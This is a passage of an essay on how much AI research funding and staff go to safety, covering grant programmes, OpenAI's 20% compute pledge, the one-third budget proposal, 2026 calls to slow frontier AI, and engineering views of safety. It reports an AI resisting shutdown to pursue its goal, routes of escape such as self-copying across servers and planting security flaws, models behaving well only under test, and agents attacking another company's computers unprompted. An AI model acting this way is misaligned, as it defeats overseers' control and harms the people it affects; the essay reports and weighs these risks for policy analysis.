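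Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend heavily on definitions. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, called work on factuality and trustworthiness the largest single topic in AI research. Factuality means that a system does not output false statements, and Kautz counts robustness, understandability and respect for human values as parts of trustworthiness. Much of this is safety research in the broad sense, which ETO put at only 2 to 3% of AI articles. Kautz gave no count, so the two claims are hard to compare, but some of the gap is probably because factuality is not among the main topics in ETO's definition.

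AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 67.5% called the subject relevant or very relevant to their own research, and 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research. However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. The percentages for ethics and safety are consistent with a group of about 160 people, a third of the total, who were presumably more interested in the subject than the rest. Other topics were rated just as highly by the people who chose them. For example, 79% of those who answered the questions on reasoning called it relevant to their work. Researchers who think ethics is short of money may think the same of robotics, and it is unclear from these answers which they would fund first.

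Safety is less prominent in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that helps computer scientists set out research directions. The paper describes six approaches that might succeed today's large neural networks: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. Safety is not one of the six, but this is weak evidence that it is a low priority, because Jensen and colleagues were looking for new ways to build AI and did not claim that their list was complete. They also recommended neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, partly because it could make systems more reliable and accountable. Progress on it might therefore improve safety without counting as safety research.

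| Agenda | Place of safety research | Request for resources |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | the whole agenda, in three areas | faster investment, no amount |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | the whole agenda, in four areas | faster public and private investment, no amount |
| International AI Safety Report | the subject of the review | endorses no particular policy |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | one of 17 chapters, shared with ethics | no share for safety |
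| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | not one of the six approaches | support for alternatives to current methods |

### The priorities of the US government

The US government recommends research and also funds a great deal of it. Its national AI research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 each made the safety and security of AI systems a main strategy. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan. The action plan is mainly about American leadership in AI, but it makes research on interpretability, control and robustness a priority for the new research plan. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the White House also wanted several agencies to support testing and evaluating models. The action plan does not reserve a share of research funding for any of this work.

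Later statements put more weight on capability and competition. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) covered a September memo that put AI and quantum computing at the top of the research priorities for fiscal year 2027. In it, officials warned that American dominance was not guaranteed. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reduced the action plan to three priorities in testimony to Congress. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists them as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Safety research could continue under these priorities, but officials would have little reason to protect it if money ran short.

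The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* in August 2026. Its AI priorities include AI security, foundation models, autonomous command systems and robotics, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. Security research should help protect models from hostile users, but it does not necessarily help with a model that pursues the wrong goal when nobody is attacking it. The strategy also directs agencies to take on more of the cost where private companies have less incentive to invest. That principle could justify public money for alignment research, but only if companies would otherwise do too little of it.

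The promised research plan may still be missing. A few days after the strategy came out, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* described an AI plan the White House science office "still owes". This could refer to the research plan or to one of the more detailed plans due to follow the strategy.

*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported the pledge in July 2026 and noted that total federal science funding is set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science. A chemist who uses a model to search for new materials is not doing safety research, and may not be doing AI research either. The figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of federal spending on safety, or as the total against which to compare that spending.

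### Grants for safety research

The grant programmes devoted to safety are worth millions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, ran a programme of about $20 million called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with part of the money coming from the funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for a further $40 million of technical safety research. The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project that July with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

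These sums should not simply be added together, because they cover different periods and some money could be counted twice. For example, a philanthropic donation to a government programme may appear in the accounts of both. Safety also means different things in different programmes. The NSF programme grew out of concern about robots and other autonomous systems, whose failures can injure people. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for its grant holders and other researchers, extends the agenda to chatbots and systems that recommend medical treatment. Safety is less clearly defined for these systems because it depends on who is using them and for what.

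A grant programme's research share is its spending divided by the total that the same kind of funder spent on AI research over the same period. For instance, NSF's safety grants could reasonably be divided by all of NSF's AI grants. Dividing by the cost of data centres instead, as people who want a striking number are often tempted to do, would make any grant programme look negligible. Casper and colleagues report that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy.

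The comparison is misleading because most of that investment is not research. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on data centres in a year and $5 billion on research, of which $250 million is for safety. Outside funders give universities another $50 million for safety research. Dividing the outside grants by the data-centre bill gives 0.1%. But total spending on safety research is $300 million out of $5.05 billion, or about 6%. The first figure is far too low because it leaves out the company's own safety research and counts machines that mostly serve paying customers.

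The company's research figure is hard to interpret because a safety team may share machines with other teams, and the accounts may not record how much machine time it used. In that case, the team's salaries would understate its cost. Computing power needs to be measured separately, and one company once promised a specific share of its computing power to safety work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

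Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups, so alignment research continued at the company, but no team was left to claim the promised computing power.

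The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It referred to computing power secured by July 2023, and not to whatever OpenAI might own later. If a company has *C*₀ units of computing power on the day of such a promise and *C* units later on, a promise that it keeps in full gives safety a share of

*0.2 × C₀ / C*.

If OpenAI's computing power grows tenfold, the team's share drops from 20% to 2%, assuming the team could use its whole allocation at once. OpenAI gave itself four years, so the share in any one year could have been lower.

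Anyone judging a future pledge should therefore look at what the percentage applies to, when the team will receive the computing power and who can check. A developer that promised a fifth of the computing power it uses for research each year, and published its accounts, would be making a real commitment to a research share, though it would still decide which projects counted as safety. Outsiders could not audit OpenAI's promise, and relied on former employees to learn that it had probably failed.

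### How many people work on safety

One researcher counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The same researcher's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, so the total nearly tripled in three years.

The researcher based the estimate on two lists of organisations, which he found through web searches and an AI research tool. He estimated each organisation's staff from its website, counting people who work part-time on safety as fractions. The technical list has 620 people at active organisations. The largest entries include the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. OpenAI has 15. These are guesses from outside, and companies don't usually publish the size of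 their safety teams.

Some entries are too high. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but an employee there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about the risks of highly advanced AI. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, first with 10 people and then with 40. Removing the smaller entry would lower the technical total by less than 2%.

The omissions matter more. One critic pointed out that the researcher had counted only people at organisations known for safety work, which leaves out most academics who study safety under another name. A language-model researcher who spends half her time on alignment would not appear. The critic also suggested looking at Chinese institutes and at university programmes on "responsible AI". Only one group on the technical list is identified as Chinese, a group of 10 people at Peking University. Yet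 ETO found thousands of safety articles with a Chinese author, and its broader definition cannot explain so large a difference.

The conference papers point to the same problem. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition and still counted 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025. That is about two for every person on the technical list, even though most papers have several authors. The number of such papers had grown eightfold since 2023, while the staff count's trend of 21% a year would give less than 50% growth over two years. The simplest explanation is that most of the new papers came from people outside the staff count. Only a small share of recent conference papers have links to known safety organisations, which supports this.

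The figure of 1,100 is therefore best read as the size of the organised safety community, including its lobbyists and policy analysts. It is too low as a count of people who do safety research in either sense. Dividing it by the number of AI researchers in the world would not give safety's share of research, because the world total would include the many academics whom the 1,100 leaves out. A fairer headcount would ask a sample of AI researchers at companies and universities how much of their time they spend on safety.

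## The case for making catastrophic risk a top research priority

The best-known request for a fixed share of AI research comes from scientists who fear that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems that outperform people in many important fields may arrive soon.
2. Nobody has a method that ensures such systems will pursue what people intend.
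3. If such a system pursues the wrong goal, people may be unable to undo the result.
4. Finding a method will take years of research, so the research has to come before the systems.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, defends all four. It was released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, along with legal scholars and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Stuart Russell, also an author, had made much of the same case alone in 2019, so the two texts are not independent expert opinions.

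### The four premises

Bengio and colleagues think such systems could arrive "within the current decade or the next", though they do not claim to know when. They report that each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computing power used to train the best models was growing about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The figure for algorithms comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not hold for language models. More computing power also does not guarantee an equal gain in ability. Still, Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level.

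The second premise is about how developers build AI. In what Russell calls the "standard model", people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks people cannot write down such an objective completely and correctly. Bengio and colleagues add that distribution shift can lead a system that behaved well in training to pursue undesirable goals.

Large language models are especially hard to check. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Russell compared such a model to a chain-link fence with about a trillion adjustable links, big enough to cover 500 square miles. Developers adjust the links until the model predicts the next word well, then adjust them again based on whether people approve of its answers. Nobody knows whether the model has picked up goals of its own along the way, and Russell concluded that there is no way to show that such models are safe. The lack of such proof is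 not evidence that they are dangerous, and an engineer could agree with Russell and still think a disaster very unlikely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. Some researchers nevertheless expect a highly intelligent machine to work out for itself what people want. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for instance, doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand the trouble perfectly well, but its objective gives it no reason to stop.

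Russell argues that a superintelligent machine pursuing the wrong goal would foresee attempts to switch it off and prevent them, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. Yann LeCun has said that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell replies that the machine would behave as if it had the instinct, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal.

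Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI system might escape human control. It could copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms have long done, or plant security flaws in the software that runs banks and supply chains and exploit them later. AI systems could also gradually take over critical work without doing either, because they are faster and cheaper than people, and companies that pay people to check AI decisions may lose business to companies that do not.

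Russell's argument about the off switch assumes a machine that steadily pursues one objective, which may be a poor description of a chatbot trained to imitate human writing. The argument about competition requires only that systems be cheap, useful and not quite reliable.

Bengio and colleagues point out that society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they think being unprepared for AI's risks would be far worse than preparing too soon. Russell's proposal would take especially long to develop. He wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want and have to learn it, and he told CNN that this means redeveloping all the theory and algorithms of AI before anyone can build competitive products. He mentioned estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on it, while companies were putting tens of billions of dollars into the standard approach.

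Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that research deserves more money, because the research also has to reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues write only that more research "may" make progress.

### The request for one third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues want public funders and big technology companies to "allocate at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to addressing the R&D challenges they describe and "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Carrier Management (2023) reported that the proposal came out a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain.

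The request is for a share of money, not of papers, people or computing power. A company that spends $6 billion a year on AI research and development would have to spend at least $2 billion of it on safety and ethics. The word "comparable" is puzzling, because that minimum could leave $4 billion for capabilities, twice as much. The two amounts would then be equal only if another $2 billion went to something else.

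Bengio and colleagues' main reason for proposing a one-third share for safety is the size of the stakes. They also estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety, and they argue that developers cannot solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more compute, as they often can with capabilities. If the premises are right, these are good reasons to spend much more on safety than at present, but they would support a fifth or a half as well as a third. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate what any of these shares would achieve.

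The money would cover nine areas of research:

| Area | Problem to work on |
|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | capable systems can exploit weak supervision, for example with false but convincing answers |
| Robustness | systems behave unpredictably in new situations |
| Interpretability and transparency | developers cannot see how large models reach their decisions |
| Inclusive development | systems are biased, and AI will affect people with many different values |
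| Emerging challenges | future systems may fail in ways known only from theory or the laboratory, such as seizing control of their own reward |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | developers often discover what a model can do only after its release |
| Evaluating alignment | a model may behave well only while someone is testing it |
| Risk assessment | harm depends on society's weaknesses as well as on the model |
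| Resilience | people will use AI for cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations |

This list is closer to the broad sense of AI safety than the narrow one. A company could spend most of its third on bias and ordinary robustness and still meet the target. That work would be useful, but it might do little to address loss of control, the risk that makes the argument urgent. Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future harms, arguing that the two often have similar causes and solutions. If they are right, the breadth of the list matters less.

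Scientists at a 2023 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety made a very similar request (IDAIS, 2023). They asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The developers' share in this version covers only safety, not ethical use, so it would be somewhat harder to meet with work on other subjects.

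### New calls in 2026

In 2026, many of the people who build the most advanced systems also issued warnings, but they mostly asked for time rather than a share of research budgets. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and two founders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

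The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026), but they did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Developing the tools would itself take research, for example on how one country could verify that another was keeping to an agreed limit.

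Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so prevention could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

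His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The time gained would go to alignment, interpretability, testing and better day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

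Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was even more worried. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The most detailed of these statements, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 28 September. Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz signed it, the last three in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). Horvitz had convened the 2009 panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. He and his co-authors now consider such an explosion possible, though uncertain, and want governments to prepare for it.

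The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision reportedly rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on its computers, compared with the thousands of people these companies employ now.

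A larger workforce would not necessarily speed up progress for long, because new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. It applies once AI does all the research:

- If *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.
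- If *r* is above 1, each generation of systems speeds up the next.

The best available estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that other things could slow progress. For instance, researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, better software alone probably could not produce explosive progress.

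Such an acceleration would matter for research priorities because safety work might not speed up as much, as Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If capabilities advanced ten times as fast while safety research kept its present pace, safety researchers would have two years to deal with what would now be twenty years of capability progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research, and report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. But people would still need to check the results, and reliable supervision by AI is an unsolved problem.

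Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support alignment and safety research with tax incentives, computing power, prizes and promises to buy successful results if existing incentives are too weak. They do not propose a particular share of research budgets. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. If AI systems did most of the research, these figures would become essential for measuring safety's share, because a headcount would mean little.

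The company employees among these authors and signatories can see systems that outsiders cannot, so their warnings are worth taking seriously. But they also have their own interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and a leading company may benefit from rules that slow its rivals. Independent academics such as Hinton and Bengio lack that particular motive, but they must rely on the companies for much of the recent evidence.

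### What the expected saving depends on

A simple calculation shows how a small reduction in risk could justify a lot of research. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *N* the number of people it would kill, and *c* the fraction of the risk that the research removes. Then

*expected lives saved = p × N × c*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today. The expected loss is 400 million lives. Research that cuts the risk by a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%, saves an expected 4 million. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, and cutting the risk by a hundredth saves an expected 8,000.

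| Chance of catastrophe | Part of the risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | a hundredth | 4,000,000 |
| 5% | a ten-thousandth | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | a hundredth | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | a ten-thousandth | 80 |

These are illustrations, not estimates, although 5% is close to the median answer in some surveys of AI researchers. The world's population is known quite accurately, so nearly all the disagreement is about *p* and *c*. A thousandfold difference in either one changes the result a thousandfold.

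People can reach very different estimates of *p* without disagreeing extremely on any single question. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that highly capable systems arrive in the next few decades, a 40% chance that they would then pursue dangerously wrong goals, and a 25% chance that people could not recover. Multiplying these gives 5%. Bob's figures are 10%, 2% and 5%, which give 0.01%. Alice's estimate is 500 times Bob's because her first and third figures are each five times his and her second is twenty times his. Their largest disagreement is about whether AI systems would pursue dangerously wrong goals, which is partly a technical question that research could help to answer.

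The fraction *c* is even harder to estimate, and it could be negative. Safety research might make a system useful enough to sell before anyone understands it, or reassure a company that should have stopped. If the research has a 60% chance of cutting a 5% risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from 4 million to 800,000.

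Even if AI safety research would save many lives, the same money might save more elsewhere. Suppose the research costs $10 billion. By Alice's estimate, that is $2,500 per expected life saved, and by Bob's it is $1.25 million. If a health programme could save lives for $5,000 each, the same money would save 2 million people. That is half as many as Alice expects the AI research to save but 250 times as many as Bob expects, so Alice should choose the research and Bob the health programme. But if Bob works for a road-safety agency that will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death, he should consider the AI research good value by that standard. A low estimate of the risk can therefore justify some safety research, depending on what else the money could fund.

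The calculation also gives the value of a whole research programme, but the share of funding that safety should get depends on the value of the next dollar. Suppose instead that the first $1 billion of research removes a hundredth of the risk and that each further billion removes half as much as the one before. For Alice, the first billion saves an expected 4 million lives, but the tenth saves only about 7,800, slightly fewer than the first billion saves for Bob. Someone who thinks the danger is grave could therefore oppose spending a third of research budgets on it. Supporters of the one-third proposal would need to show that the later billions are still worth spending.

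### Whether it is too early

Andrew Ng compares the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars, which suggests that it is too distant to deserve much research now. Russell replies that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. If dangerous systems are 30 years away and the research takes 20, researchers can wait ten years. If the systems are 15 years away, the research should have started five years ago. Nobody knows either number, and Russell thinks research on a serious threat should start early when the preparation time is unknown.

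He also thinks Ng's comparison is unfair, because companies are investing heavily in more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggests a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Ng's objection is weaker than it was in 2019 because the case for short timescales has become stronger. A better version of the objection is that researchers cannot learn much about dangerous systems until they have something similar to study. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 proposal to pause AI development. He thinks a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria".

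Amodei was explaining why companies should not have slowed down, not arguing against safety research. His own career suggests that some early research proves useful later. In 2017 he worked with Christiano and others on training systems from human preferences, and developers later used this technique to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. The method did not guarantee alignment, but it was ready when language models became good enough to need it. Early research is probably more useful when researchers develop general methods than when they try to predict the faults of a particular future system.

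If the danger is very near, more research funding may come too late. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away and the necessary research takes four. A larger budget would help in time only if it doubled the speed of the research, which is difficult when new researchers take years to train. The alternative is to delay the systems by two years. This probably explains why the calls of 2026 are mainly about the pace of AI development, while those of 2023 gave a figure for research spending.

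In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees on both points in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Both men think the danger is serious, but they disagree about how long the safety research will take, and neither has good evidence for his view.

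### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd results. Suppose a man claims that his project has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving 10³⁰ people over the future of humanity. The expected number of lives saved is 10¹⁵, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive, so the calculation implies that he should get the entire research budget. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else. Many people conclude that decision-makers should ignore such chances.

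Advocates of giving catastrophic risk top priority can reply that they are not relying on tiny chances. If research removes a hundredth of a 5% risk, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Aviation regulators take much smaller chances seriously. If the risk is 0.01%, the same research has only a 1 in a million chance. Someone who ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 would therefore fund the research in the first case but not in the second.

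A rule of this kind has to apply to the whole research effort, because a decision about how computer science should divide its effort depends on what all the groups could achieve together. If the risk is 5% and a thousand research groups share the work equally, each group has only a 1 in 2 million chance of making the difference. If each applied the rule separately, all of them would stop, even though together they easily pass it.

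The example with 8 billion lives counts only people alive today, so it also avoids the most extreme version of the problem. Some advocates add everyone who might live in the future, which could make the stakes trillions of times larger. They can then justify the research at almost any probability, which makes the charge of fanaticism much more serious. The argument is more persuasive without future people, as long as the risk is a few per cent.

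The reply is weakest on whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is a few per cent. A home insurer can count the houses that burned down last year, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base an estimate on. Russell would say that the lack of a record doesn't show that the chance is tiny either. He gives, as an example of a bad argument, the claim that machines cannot kill millions of people in the future because they have never done so.

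Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, as if developers were "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. The relevant *p* in the calculation is therefore the risk that would remain after the safety work that people would do anyway. If companies would do most of the useful research without being asked, there is less risk left for additional research funding to reduce.

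### Whether anyone knows which research would help

Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the fundamental problems in time. They think it is worth trying because many of these problems have received comparatively little work, so the easier discoveries may still be available. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because researchers may also neglect a problem when nobody has a good idea of how to begin.

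People who share the worry disagree about what to study. Russell thinks that the standard model is bad engineering and that AI needs new foundations. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A large share of the safety papers at leading conferences are about attacking and retraining language models. If Russell is right, much of this research improves a kind of system that developers ought to replace. His own programme, however, risks producing good theory for machines that nobody builds if Amodei is right. A budget of one third could pay for both, but funders would still have to decide how to divide it.

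Funders could spread their money across several approaches. If ten approaches each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because several approaches depend on observing how a model behaves in tests, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could make them all fail at once. Funders would therefore do better to choose approaches that would fail for different reasons, such as behavioural tests and attempts to understand a model's internal workings.

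Safety research can also be valuable when it fails. Bengio and colleagues write that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need extreme measures to stop competing companies from cutting corners. Convincing evidence that the available methods do not work would help governments decide when to take those measures. This is a reason to spend more on evaluation, which is useful whichever approach turns out to be best. Yet evaluations of dangerous capabilities made up less than 3% of the safety papers in both recent conference counts.

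## The case that safety is a matter of engineering and process

Airliners, nuclear power stations and railways can all kill people in large numbers, and engineers have made them much safer without solving anything like the alignment problem. Some computer scientists and safety engineers think that AI developers should mostly do what those industries already do. People who take this view make three claims, which do not always go together:

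1. AI is software, and documentation, testing and legal liability are enough to keep it under control.
2. Safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, so no model is safe on its own.
3. Nobody can reliably align a model whose workings are opaque, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted part and check it from outside.

If documentation, testing and liability are enough, AI safety depends more on diligent managers and good courts than on a new branch of computer science. But someone who regards models as untrusted parts may want plenty of safety research, focused on checkers and system design rather than alignment.

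### AI as ordinary software

Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, made the simplest version of the case in the abstract of a 2019 talk for the technology publisher O'Reilly. She described AI as "a software engineering technique", not a newly discovered species, and complained that developers often ignored good practice when they used it. In her view, people can safely use extremely complex AI systems if they provide enough documentation, live testing and ring-fencing (limits on what a system can affect) to show that they took proper care. She considered the legal and technical problems of control fairly well understood, and thought the real difficulty was finding the political will to hold people accountable for what their systems do.

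Some evidence from industry supports the view that safety is a matter of engineering and process. *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, an interview published by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports that some companies manage the risks of AI badly even though the rules on risk and safety barriers already apply to it. Those companies need to follow the rules rather than wait for new research. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, also shows that practice varies. One practitioner was helping to write an international standard for AI in road vehicles, while another, at a mid-sized company, wanted "constant validation" but had no systematic way of doing it.

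Liability is a weak incentive against the largest harms, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 million. The company would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 million to remove the risk, even though this would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

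Ordinary software engineering may also provide less assurance than Bryson's argument needs. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University told a software engineering conference in July 2026 that her field likes the idea of proving programs correct but seldom does it. Shaw (2026) explains in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that engineers usually work until a program is good enough for its purpose. How good that is depends on how much harm a failure would do and how likely a person is to notice trouble in time. A spelling checker can make many mistakes because the writer sees them, but a car's braking system can make hardly any.

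Shaw thinks AI makes this judgement harder because its results are statistical predictions. Much of what people want from a system is also never written down, so it leaves little trace in training data. Her example of an ordinary failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when the security company sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code in February but treated the new file as mere data. This should worry AI developers, since a huge file of learned numbers, rather than hand-written code, determines most of a language model's behaviour.

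Shaw wants engineers to compare the many available ways of gaining confidence in software and choose combinations that are worth their cost. But she says they have so far failed to develop a systematic understanding of which methods work best. If she is right, "do normal software engineering" is incomplete advice even for conventional programs.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines the field as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. It covers laws, management and human psychology as well as machinery. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies her ideas to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report. He thinks the report focuses too much on technical fixes to models and often confuses safety with reliability.

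A component is reliable if it does its own job consistently, but reliability is not enough for safety and not always necessary for it. Dobbe gives the example of an accurate facial recognition system used by people who want to persecute a minority, who can do more harm the better it works. Airlines use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but they stay safe because pilots receive new measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes.

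*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people should try to make applications safe, not AI as a technology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, among others, for treating AI safety as continuous with safety engineering.

Dobbe is much less optimistic than Bryson about complex systems, and he borrows Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to explain why. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but software has no such physical limit, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure encourages them to patch the system instead of redesigning it. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because its inner workings are obscure and its developers hope other companies will build many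 different products on the same model.

He therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse, or no AI at all. He also objects to relying on users to notice a model's mistakes. He thinks developers are responsible for preventing harm from malfunctions they know about, because that harm is foreseeable. Under this version of the engineering view, a company might have to hold back a product that had passed all its tests.

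### How engineers make an aircraft system safe

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful example of a system in service because its engineers did most of this work well and one part very badly. Its flight-control software, MCAS, pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the airflow. The software worked as its designers specified, but false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights in 2018 and 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

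Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have long worked on critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they describe how engineers normally make such a system safe, in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. State what the system should do.
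3. Look for circumstances in which it could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements that limit what the system may do and how often it may fail.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
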